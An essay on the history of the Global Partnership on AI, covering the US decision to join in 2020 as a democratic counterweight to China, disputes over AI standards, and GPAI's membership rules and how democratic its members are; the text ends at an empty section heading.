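# The Global Partnership on AI as a Democratic Counterweight to China, and the United States' Entry in 2020

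## How the partnership began and why the United States stayed out

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body in which governments work with researchers, companies and civil society groups on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI). Canada and France proposed it in 2018. It launched on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members, and in July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States was the last Group of Seven country to join. It agreed in May 2020, after holding out for well over a year, and its officials then presented GPAI as a way for democracies to respond to China's use of AI.

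The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its chair rotates each year, and the country holding it has a large say over the agenda. Canada held the chair in 2018 and France in 2019, so the two sponsors of GPAI had two years in a row to push their plan. The OECD has a treaty, a headquarters in Paris and a large staff. Its member governments use it to compare policies and agree on common standards. It had 36 members in May 2019 and has 38 today, most of them wealthy democracies. The United States belongs to both the G7 and the OECD, while China belongs to neither.

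### The OECD AI Principles

GPAI took its stated values from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. An OECD committee based its draft on the work of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who had met four times.

The first half of the text sets out five principles, mainly for "AI actors", meaning the organizations and people that deploy or operate AI systems. AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, and it should respect human-centred values and fairness. People should be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system, understand the outcome, and challenge it if it harms them. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life. Those who run them should be accountable for how they work.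 The second half makes five recommendations to governments: to fund research and open datasets; to build the data and infrastructure AI needs; to help systems move from the laboratory into use, partly through controlled trials; to prepare workers for the change; and to cooperate across borders, including on technical standards.

Democracy appears in the second principle, which states that AI actors "should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The examples that follow include freedom, privacy, non-discrimination, social justice and labor rights, but not elections, parliaments or independent courts. The sentence concerns the conduct of people who run AI systems and sets no condition on how a country governs itself. When the OECD revised the Recommendation in May 2024, it put "democratic values" in the principle's heading. In the 2019 version, the words had appeared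 only in the body.

The Recommendation is not legally binding. A government that accepts it, an "Adherent" in OECD language, makes a political commitment to do its best to follow it. Countries outside the OECD may adhere too. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania as initial adherents alongside the 36 members. Malta and Ukraine had followed by 2020. The text has had some influence, and according to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations now use its definition of an AI system.

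American officials supported the principles. Michael Kratsios, then President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, spoke at the OECD in Paris the day before the adoption. In the speech, which survives in a copy on the database LittleSis, he said that the United States had helped to draft the principles, and he described those about to sign as "America and like-minded democracies of the world". He praised the text for its light touch and warned that a rush into "onerous and duplicative regulations" would give the advantage to authoritarian governments. The two ideas that later governed American policy toward GPAI, fear of regulation and rivalry with authoritarian states, both appear in this speech, a year before the United States joined.

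Less than three weeks later the principles also gained the support of a much less like-minded group, the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes the G7 countries and other large economies, such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. On 8 and 9 June 2019 the trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019) met in Tsukuba, Japan, with every member present, and committed to an approach to AI guided by non-binding "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text. Their leaders welcomed these at the Osaka summit the same month. In the annex containing them, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which is a weaker formula. The annex kept the OECD's sentence on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values unchanged.

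China had endorsed the same language about democratic values as the United States, but it had not become an Adherent to the OECD Recommendation, a formal difference that matters for who could later claim a seat in GPAI. Nobody checked whether signatories lived up to the principles, so endorsement alone could not be used to distinguish democracies from their rivals, and anyone who wanted to use the principles to keep China out would have to judge conduct.

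### From study group to partnership

The Canadian and French plan is older than the principles. It first appears in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, which Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced on 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada. The two governments called for an "international study group" of government experts, joined by specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would work independently, supported by a small permanent structure, and would become a global reference point for research on AI and its consequences. A task force was to report by the end of the year on how to set up the group, and the results would go to the G7.

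By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Trudeau and Mounir Mahjoubi, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, announced it at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal (McIntyre, 2018, *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI*). Mahjoubi expected both G7 and EU countries to take part (Engadget, 2018, *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel*). The mandate, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, provided for reports and assessments at members' request. It went further than the June statement, which had referred to understanding the technology and sharing research, because the panel's analysis was now to "guide AI policy development".

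At the Montreal conference, France promoted the panel as "an IPCC of AI", according to Chivot's *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of Europe's data rules. The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the United Nations body whose experts assess the science of global warming for governments. Governments treat its findings as the common factual basis for climate negotiations. The comparison does not appear in the panel's mandate, but it gave the plan a memorable label and suggested considerable ambition.

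The first public count of supporters came five months later, when G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May 2019 with guests from Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand, whom the G7's *Chair's Summary* lists as "other democracies". Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan, the European Union, India and New Zealand had told the two sponsors they were interested in IPAI. The United States attended the meeting, but it was the only G7 country that had neither sponsored IPAI nor expressed interest. Australia and Chile had not expressed interest either.

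The sponsors went ahead and published a draft declaration the next day. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists the ten values to which participants would commit. One was to "promote and protect democratic values, processes and institutions". This is firmer than the OECD wording because it covers institutions and would commit the participants themselves. The panel would have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts, and it would launch formally at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. Cédric O, who had succeeded Mahjoubi, said that France was working to "onboard other countries, especially within the G7", where only the United States had yet to join.

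The Biarritz summit did not launch the partnership. On 26 August the leaders of the G7, Australia, Chile, India and South Africa agreed to the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), in which they "acknowledge" a "Global Partnership on AI", an initiative of Canada and France, "as well as other related initiatives". That is faint support in diplomatic language, and in the next sentence the same leaders "welcome" the OECD's readiness to help with their work on AI. The French version, the G7's *Stratégie de Biarritz pour une transformation numérique ouverte, libre et sûre* (2019), is weaker still, with the leaders using "prenons note", or take note. The later *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) credits Trudeau and Macron with establishing the partnership that day, but the summit text does not support so strong a claim. Eleven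 days after the summit agreement, however, Canada and Quebec announced a center of expertise in Montreal as part of the partnership, with 10 million Canadian dollars over five years from the federal government and 5 million from the province.

The Biarritz text used the new name without explaining it. The change may have been a concession to Washington, since "partnership" sounds less like a scientific authority than "panel" and drops the echo of the IPCC, but this is a guess. There is firmer evidence that the described task changed. The leaders wrote of sharing research results and best practices and of bringing international initiatives together, which is close to the language of June 2018, and they dropped the December phrase about guiding policy development. The OECD described the partnership in similar terms that year, as a body that would "inform policy debates" with long-term thinking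 from experts (quoted in Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*, 2020).

### The American objection

Kratsios, by then the chief technology officer of the United States, explained the refusal in May 2020, after it had ended. In Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*, he said the administration had hesitated because it found the plan "overly focused on regulation" and too little concerned with research, development and commercialization. *US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press story carried by Manufacturing Business Technology, similarly reported that the administration, the "lone holdout" in the G7, had argued that too much attention to regulation would hamper American innovation. Kratsios added that American negotiators had worked to make clear that the group would not set standards or make policy.

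An official who explains a refusal after reversing it has an interest in presenting it as a bargaining position that worked. FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery* gave a less flattering explanation for the refusal, the administration's habit of avoiding international agreements. Kratsios conceded a general skepticism toward such agreements in a Bloomberg interview, which the South China Morning Post published as *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*.

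That habit does not fully explain why the United States stayed out. In the four months from May to August 2019, the same administration backed the OECD AI Principles, the G20 version and the Biarritz strategy, and the White House later listed all three among its international documents on AI. Unlike them, IPAI would be a standing institution, with its own secretariat and experts, producing reports meant to steer policy. A government that is content to sign non-binding principles may still not want a body that keeps interpreting them. Kratsios's speech of May 2019 fits this reading. Although he did not mention the panel, he argued that research should come before any proposal to regulate, and that governments should not act on harms that had yet to appear.

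The evidence for the charge is mixed. IPAI would have had no regulatory power, and the draft declaration of May 2019 included a commitment to stimulate innovation. But the eight sample themes for the panel's work in the December 2018 mandate mostly concern privacy, trust, the future of work, "Governance, Laws and Justice", human rights and equity. Data access and the adoption of AI are the closest to business, and no theme is about advancing the technology itself. By contrast, the OECD AI Principles, which Washington liked, begin their advice to governments with investment in research. French officials also did little to reassure the Americans. The French Foreign Ministry's *Transparency and accountability* lists GPAI's aims as independent global expertise and a "focus on ethical regulation".

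Kay Mathiesen, a specialist in computer ethics at Northeastern University, pointed out to the Associated Press that American technology companies operate everywhere, so they might have to follow whatever rules the rest of the G7 developed, even if their own government stayed out. The United States would then give up influence over the rules without gaining much protection from them. Its underlying objection has outlasted the dispute over IPAI. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

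### The case against an "IPCC of AI"

Chivot had made a fuller argument against the panel, independently of the White House, in the week of the Montreal conference. Chivot argued that the climate panel, the IPCC, can work because its experts review a scientific literature about which there is an objective truth. But experts cannot settle the hard questions about AI by reading more papers. Countries will differ, for example, on how much economic disruption to accept in return for technological progress.

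Chivot's second complaint was duplication. The United Nations already had a center studying the risks and benefits of AI and robotics, EU countries had signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and a European Commission expert group was working on ethical guidelines. Third, Chivot argued that France was neglecting other problems. France planned to invest 1.5 billion euros in AI through 2022, more than its neighbors, but Europe still trailed the United States and Asia in private investment, and Chivot blamed the EU's data protection law for worsening the problem. Chivot thought the G7 should instead connect research laboratories, as Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the French institute DATAIA had begun to do.

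The point about objective truth is the best of these, but it proves less than Chivot wanted. The IPCC also assesses ways of cutting emissions and their costs, which involves value judgments throughout, and it leaves the choice to governments. An AI panel could have done the same for questions that evidence can inform, such as which jobs are changing or how often a kind of system fails. The argument is a better objection to a panel that would issue ethical judgments, and the mandate left that possibility open by including human rights and cultural diversity among its perspectives.

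Canada and France argued for the panel without answering their critics point by point. The closest they came to answering the charge of duplication was in the mandate, which said IPAI would follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, look for gaps and improve coordination. Against the charge of hostility to business, they could point to their formula, which had included "innovation and economic growth" alongside human rights since June 2018. In May 2019 Navdeep Bains, the Canadian innovation minister, promised that the panel would help all citizens share in the economic and social benefits of AI, and Cédric O argued that AI could serve humanity as a whole only if there was an international platform for it. Neither minister explained how a panel could find expert consensus on questions of value.

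China hardly figures in this debate. Chivot worried that Europe would fall behind, and the sponsors spoke of humanity. When French leaders named what they opposed, they named more than one thing. Chivot quotes Macron's warning about both the "opaque privatization of AI" and its "potentially despotic usage". Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's national AI strategy, made a similar point to a parliamentary committee in September 2019. He described AI as subject to political influence from Asia and commercial influence from North America, and said Europe had to assert its own model between them (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle*, 2019). Pailhès was speaking of French strategy in general, but if the same thinking lay behind the panel, France also hoped to counterbalance American companies, and the Trump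 administration had one more reason to stay out.

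## Why the United States joined in May 2020, and the argument for a democratic counterweight

France began citing China in its case for the partnership in December 2019, when Cédric O discussed the partnership's future with Kratsios in Washington. In an interview afterwards, O said he sympathised with American concerns about slowing technology companies, but pointed to China's use of facial recognition for state security. "If you don't want a Chinese model in western countries," he argued, countries had to agree on common rules. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), published in WIRED on 6 January, reported this remark and the response of Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, who feared that the group would be "too heavy-handed" and would duplicate the OECD's work. Less than five months later the United States joined, and Kratsios gave China as the reason.

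### From the op-ed to the launch

Kratsios made the case in *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), a Wall Street Journal op-ed published on 27 May. It opens by contrasting American laboratories, which were using AI to look for COVID-19 treatments, with the Chinese Communist Party, which was "reportedly" using it to find and punish critics of its pandemic response and to assign color codes that determined who had to quarantine. Kratsios wrote that nations therefore faced "a stark choice", and that G7 technology ministers would agree the next day to launch GPAI with other democracies. According to FedScoop, he also wrote that the United States would "push back" as Chinese companies tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

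The ministers met by video on 28 May. The United States held the G7 chair in 2020, so Kratsios and Kelvin Droegemeier, Trump's science adviser, led the meeting. They issued the *Science and Technology Ministers' Declaration on COVID-19* (2020), a pandemic document that includes GPAI as one of five commitments. The others concern research priorities, open data, high-performance computing, and broadband and remote services. The declaration refers to shared democratic values and does not mention China.

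Kratsios was blunter in interviews that day. He told the Associated Press that China had a record of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape surveillance standards at the United Nations. The Daily Excelsior ran the story as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. Kratsios also told Fox News that China "will not be able to join this organization" because its conduct fell short of the group's principles.

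Fox News expected Australia, New Zealand and Slovenia to join the G7 countries. By the formal launch on 15 June, India, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union had also joined, bringing the number of founding members to 15. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. The statement does not mention China either, but the Indian news site The Quint noted China's absence and reported that the coalition was "being seen as a means to counter China's growing influence".

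### Why the refusal ended

Rivalry with China is the official explanation, but it doesn't easily explain the timing. The administration had already imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies when Cédric O made the China argument in December, and it still said no. The idea was familiar in Washington by then. In February 2020, *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a report from a Georgetown University research center, was already promoting a "democratic way of AI". But relations with Beijing had changed by late May. Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reported that, on the day of the op-ed, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States could no longer certify Hong Kong as politically autonomous. Kratsios told Bloomberg that the pandemic had made fears about China more urgent.

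The United States' turn as G7 chair better explains why it joined in May 2020. While France held the chair, the United States could stay out with few consequences. Had it stayed out in 2020, it would have chaired a group whose six other members were building an institution without it. Simonite reported in January that those six and several other countries were meeting every two weeks and hoped to launch in early 2020. Another refusal would probably not have stopped them, and joining allowed the administration to launch the partnership at a meeting it ran.

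The pandemic was probably more an occasion for the United States to join GPAI than a cause. It gave the ministers a reason to meet and GPAI a first task, using AI against Covid-19, that was hard to call heavy-handed. But the declaration's other four commitments did not depend on GPAI, and the ministers could have cooperated on the virus without GPAI.

GPAI's revised scope fits Kratsios's assurance that it would not set standards or make policy. The founders assigned it research and applied projects, while the OECD, which agreed to host the secretariat, kept the lead on policy (OECD 2020). The working group on innovation and commercialization addresses Kratsios's complaint that the original plan neglected both, so it may have been an American request, though this is an inference.

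Some of these changes came too early to explain a decision in May 2020. By the Biarritz summit of August 2019, the sponsors had dropped their phrase about guiding policy. A French notice of the launch, FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, dates Macron's announcement of an OECD-hosted secretariat to October 2019. Parker was still complaining about duplication in January 2020, after both changes.

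The changes of scope probably made membership acceptable to the United States, and its G7 chair made joining urgent. The China argument then gave the administration a way to defend a multilateral commitment that was out of character. A month earlier, Aaronson (2020), in *America's uneven approach to AI and its consequences*, had called the administration's approach to AI "nationalistic, protectionist, and insular" and judged that it had alienated Canada, France and Japan, all G7 partners. The China argument could still have been sincere, since Kratsios had been warning about authoritarian governments for a year. But The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) was probably right to doubt that the motives were only ethical, because closer ties with other democracies would also help the United States keep its lead in AI.

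Global Government Forum offered another explanation, that the administration feared China would gain too much influence in the group if the United States did not join. That is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's statement that China could not join.

### Is China shaping how AI is used and standardized?

The argument for a democratic counterweight has three premises: that China is shaping how AI is used and standardized, including outside its borders; that democracies need a common response; and that a body without China can provide one.

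Kratsios's evidence about standards had been public for half a year. In late 2019, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported from leaked documents that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. Segal (2019) noted in *Cyber Week in Review* that Washington had already blacklisted ZTE and Dahua on security grounds.

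Technical standards mostly let equipment from different makers work together, but they are contested because some governments turn them into policy. According to the Financial Times, governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly do this with ITU standards. Richard Wingfield, a lawyer at the human rights organization Global Partners Digital, told the newspaper that African states tend to follow China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write their own standards. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute said in Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) that China offers poorer countries equipment and funding on condition that they use its standards, which makes the standards harder to change later.

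The best-documented case is a China Telecom proposal on facial recognition in video surveillance. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) describes a system that would extract facial features from pictures and video, store them in a searchable database, and compare whole libraries of faces with each other. Suggested uses included finding suspects, checking in hotel guests, and tracing the movements of people who often appeared at certain points in a shopping mall. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, adds that the stored features included race and skin color. Critics, many of them European, objected that this invited discrimination and argued that legislatures, not a technical body, should decide when facial recognition is lawful.

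The critics won after several governments insisted that the ITU move the proposal from a lighter approval procedure to a stricter one, meant for subjects with policy implications. The ITU's record of the item, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), shows that it was registered in November 2017, moved to the stricter procedure in March 2020, two months before Kratsios's op-ed, and dropped in April 2021, within a year of GPAI's launch. Neither *Geopolitics of digital standards* nor ITIF credits GPAI with any part in this.

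The ITU continued to work on other surveillance standards despite the defeat of one proposal. In December 2022 it approved *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022), whose supporters included Huawei, China Telecom and Dahua. Another standard, *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025), passed the consent stage in October 2025.

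Chinese influence in standards bodies is concentrated at the ITU. *Geopolitics of digital standards* counted 317 posts in the ITU's standards arm in 2021 for rapporteurs, who lead work on particular questions. Chinese organizations held 29% of these posts and American ones 5%. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), China ran only about 9% of committee secretariats, which put it sixth. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols, China supplied 3% of working-group chairs and the United States 56%. ITIF points out that ITU standards are voluntary and that China often fails to win support for its proposals there.

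Other countries also work on standards for surveillance technology. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, in which China holds no secretariat, has adopted more than 100 biometric standards, some of which probably carry the same risks of discrimination and loss of privacy.

Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, written as the Biden administration took office, cites a 2018 Freedom House count of 18 countries that had bought AI surveillance tools from China. Overall, the evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that Chinese companies export surveillance systems and have real influence in one important standards body, but it does not show that China was setting the world's rules for AI.

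### Did democracies need a common answer?

The facial-recognition case suggests that they did, since the objectors succeeded by acting together, and so does the "New IP" affair. In 2019 Huawei proposed a new design for the internet's basic protocols, which critics feared would make central control and monitoring easier. According to ITIF, industry representatives alerted the American government late, and the United States, the European Union and others then stopped the plan. But in both cases governments succeeded inside the ITU by using its existing procedures, so the cases are good evidence for coordination but weaker evidence for a new organization.

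Cédric O and Kratsios also agreed more about the threat than about how to respond to it. O had argued that democracies needed common rules because of China. Kratsios shared the concern about China but made it a condition of joining that GPAI would write no rules. The Brookings paper contains the same tension. It recommends cooperation among like-minded democracies, but it lists two challenges to American leadership in AI, China and the "prescriptive regulation" that other governments might adopt. The European Union, a founding member of GPAI, was preparing such regulation at the time.

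Aaronson objects more fundamentally that AI is a global public good, which improves when researchers from many countries test and correct one another's work. In Aaronson's view, Chinese innovation may reduce America's lead, but it also "invigorates American researchers". This argument does little to answer the worry about surveillance, because scientists can share research without their governments accepting China's use of facial recognition. But it does count against GPAI in particular, because research was GPAI's main remaining task after the United States ruled out standards and policy.

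### Offsetting standards without setting them

GPAI could not directly offset anyone's influence over standards, because it was not allowed to set rival ones. It also had no formal vote at the ITU, where only governments have one.

In his op-ed, Kratsios likened GPAI to the Prague Proposals on the security of 5G mobile networks. According to Bloomberg, the United States and 31 other countries agreed in Prague in 2019 on cybersecurity standards with warnings about certain suppliers, widely taken to mean Huawei and ZTE. Kratsios said the 5G and AI efforts both aimed to limit Chinese companies' expansion abroad. But the Prague text gave governments grounds for rejecting a bidder, while GPAI's founding statement contains no supplier criteria or purchasing commitments. In July 2020, Biometric Update's *G7 AI partnership seeks standards to support shared values, counter China's influence* called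 GPAI "a defensive move" and took the creation of AI standards to be its most obvious goal. That reading followed naturally from the China argument, but the United States had given up the creation of standards in negotiations.

The best reply is that standards come late in a longer process. Before a government can oppose or improve a proposal, it needs evidence about how systems fail and people who understand both the technology and the procedure. ITIF advises governments to bring standards specialists and human rights experts together and to coordinate with like-minded partners before problems reach the ITU. GPAI's working groups could have supported that work with studies and contacts, while members argued the case in the bodies that do set standards. If Wingfield is right that African states follow China partly because they lack resources, free and practical guidance would also address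 one cause. Public commitments by large economies to the same principles also have some value as a signal, because companies learn what those markets are likely to expect.

This reply supports only the weaker claim that GPAI could help democracies compete over standards, slowly and through others. Even that would have required GPAI to reach the countries where Chinese standards spread, and none of its 15 founding members was in Africa or the Middle East. Guidance also does little for a city choosing between a subsidized Chinese camera network and no network. In Axios, Kara Frederick of the Center for a New American Security pointed instead to an American technology policy that funds research and development at home.

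### Rival forums and a new coalition

Leaving China out of an international body makes it easier for democracies to agree on limits to surveillance. But it is a handicap when the danger comes from highly capable AI systems, because an accident or an attack involving a Chinese system could harm people anywhere. Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States and the European Union.

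Exclusion also gave China something to campaign against. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a closed expert discussion of the plan. China was presenting itself as a partner that helps countries build their own AI capability, in contrast to an exclusive club. The experts were not very impressed. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and some saw more appearance than commitment. The organization is a weak rival so far, but its appeal comes from the openness that Kratsios had ruled out for GPAI.

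The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was more inclusive. It brought together all 193 member states, including China and, only at working level, the United States. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A coalition that wants to win over undecided governments would therefore have to offer practical help as well as principles.

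By then, the United States itself had moved away from building coalitions around shared values. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. After its June 2026 summit, it had 24 signatories, including Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy.

The idea of an American-led bloc came up again at the G7 that same month. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, citing people who spoke anonymously to CNBC, that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards at a closed lunch during the summit in Évian, France. Amodei's suggestions included organized access to the most advanced models and trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney,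 reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing", which would be hard to achieve without China. The lunch produced no binding commitments, and The Next Web's account does not mention GPAI.

These proposals are still based on the premise that a group without China can provide the answer, but they use different means. A coalition can withhold chips and access to models, whereas GPAI had nothing comparable to offer or withhold. The new coalition would also shape standards, which the United States had not allowed GPAI to do. Its weakness is its dependence on Washington. Five days before the lunch, the American government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched the models off worldwide, including for customers in allied countries. Tanner and colleagues report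 that many Pax Silica signatories were seeking reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

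## Who was admitted and who was kept out

No rule barred China from GPAI, so when Kratsios told Fox News that China could not join, he was predicting how its members would behave. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) described membership as "open to all countries, including emerging and developing countries". Applicants had to be committed to the values in the OECD AI Principles, but they did not have to be democracies. This shared values test is the closest thing GPAI has to a democracy requirement, though how closely it resembles one depends on who judges the applicants.

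### Admission before the merger

GPAI's *Terms of Reference*, which ministers approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, set out the admission procedure in most detail. An applicant sent a letter of intent giving its reasons for joining and confirming that it endorsed the OECD values. Adherents to the OECD Recommendation had already endorsed them. Any other country could endorse Annex A, which copied the Recommendation's five principles and five recommendations to governments word for word.

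The Executive Council, in which officials from every member met three times a year, then assessed the application. It considered the country's commitment to responsible AI and the shared values, how actively it had advanced responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and the expertise of AI specialists in its region. The Steering Committee, which had six seats for governments and six for outside experts, could send comments. The Executive Council made a recommendation, and the Ministerial Council decided. Ministers voted only if a member objected, in which case admission required a two-thirds majority. A rejected country could reapply.

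In March 2021 the Steering Committee had also approved a set of evidence for judging applicants. GPAI's *Frame for letter of intent and reference metrics* (2021) suggests consulting three measures of democracy and freedom, from the research project V-Dem, the American organization Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, along with an index of AI surveillance. It also invites applicants to describe, in no more than 150 words, their policies on digital surveillance, online content restrictions and access to public services. GPAI therefore expected its members to consider how an applicant was governed, but the document sets no minimum score on any index, so members could decide how much a bad score mattered.

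A country could also lose its membership. The Steering Committee or the Executive Council could vote by simple majority to review whether a member was acting consistently with the shared values. The member could submit information for a written report, and the Ministerial Council could then end its membership by a two-thirds vote. An expelled country could reapply, explaining what it had done about the concerns in the report. Every country that had joined by 2022 is still on the current list, so if any of them was expelled, it was later readmitted.

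### The merger and the present rules

The 2022 rules lasted less than two years. GPAI's hosting agreement with the OECD was due to expire at the end of 2023, and talks on a replacement failed. The members extended the arrangement by six months while a working group, which began with 18 members, looked for a lasting solution. The group proposed either a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint body with it, and in March 2024 GPAI's members chose the joint body.

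GPAI (2024) described the resulting integrated partnership in a concept note of 26 June. It listed the benefits as less duplication, wider participation and lower costs, with the annual contribution falling from 54,000 euros to 20,000 for members that do not already fund the OECD's core budget. China does not appear in the note.

The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists the current conditions for membership. A new member must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it is proactive in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute. It must keep meeting these conditions and pay annual dues of 20,000 euros. A country starts by emailing the secretariat, and after a preliminary examination it may be invited to complete an application form. All members see the form, and the Plenary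 decides on admission by consensus.

Endorsing Annex A is therefore no longer enough for a newcomer, and a single member can now block an application that once needed only two-thirds approval. Expelling a member has probably become harder too. The concept note contains no equivalent of the 2022 review, and if removal required consensus in the Plenary, the member facing expulsion might be able to block it.

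### From 15 members to 47

GPAI's 15 founders were 14 countries and the European Union. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined on 4 December 2020, according to the Polish government's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. GPAI had 25 members by the end of the Paris summit of 11 and 12 November 2021. The new members were Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden, according to the list in the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*.

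The only reported refusals also came at the Paris summit. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported that four countries had their candidacies rejected, "at least for the moment". (It counted five new members, one fewer than the OECD's list implies.) Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told Al-Monitor that GPAI consisted of technologically advanced countries that believed in the values of equality and democracy promoted by the OECD. That sounds like a political test, but Al-Monitor neither named the four nor gave reasons, and they may instead have lacked enough AI expertise. Lobbying also seems to have mattered, since Israel's ambassador to international organizations in Paris said he had worked for months on his country's candidacy.

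Ministers welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye as members in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, according to the meeting's declaration. GPAI then had 28 member countries and the EU. The Serbian government's *Serbia becomes member of Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence* described the membership criteria as progress in developing AI and a commitment to developing it responsibly. It did not list democracy among them, though Vedel had emphasized it a year earlier.

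The largest expansion came in July 2024, when the merger brought in the 16 OECD countries that were not yet members, including Chile, Colombia, Greece, Hungary, Norway and Switzerland. None of them was assessed individually. The justification in the concept note was that all OECD countries had already adhered to the Recommendation. The OECD counted 44 countries after the merger. Malta and Saudi Arabia raised the number to 46 in February 2026 and were the first countries from outside the OECD to join since 2022.

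### How democratic is the membership?

V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into four types. According to Our World in Data (2026), an electoral democracy holds meaningful, free and fair multi-party elections. A liberal democracy also protects individual and minority rights, and its legislature and courts constrain the government. An electoral autocracy holds multi-party elections that are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. Citizens of a closed autocracy cannot choose either their government or their legislature in multi-party elections.

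The table compares three membership lists with V-Dem's ratings for 2020, 2022 and 2025. The 2025 ratings come from the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). The table leaves out the European Union, which V-Dem does not rate.

| Membership list | Countries | Rated autocracies | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 | 2 | India, Singapore |
| November 2022 | 28 | 4 | India, Serbia, Singapore, Türkiye |
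| February 2026 | 46 | At least 6 | Hungary, India, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Singapore, Türkiye |

GPAI has always been much more democratic than the world as a whole. *India remains electoral autocracy* (Madhyamam, 2026) reports that V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Just over half of all countries were therefore autocracies, compared with about one in seven GPAI members. GPAI's share has hardly changed since 2020, but Saudi Arabia is its first closed autocracy.

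The share of autocracies among GPAI's members is also a poor measure of their standing within it. GPAI repeatedly chose leaders that V-Dem does not classify as democracies. India held the chair when GPAI merged with the OECD, and Serbia was next in line. Singapore co-chaired the meeting that welcomed Saudi Arabia.

How democratic these members look depends partly on the index. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* scores countries out of 100 on political rights and civil liberties. It rates India, Hungary and Singapore Partly Free, its middle category, and Türkiye and Saudi Arabia Not Free. An official defending the membership could reasonably cite Freedom House for the first three countries, but neither index supports the case for Türkiye or Saudi Arabia.

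### Five hard cases

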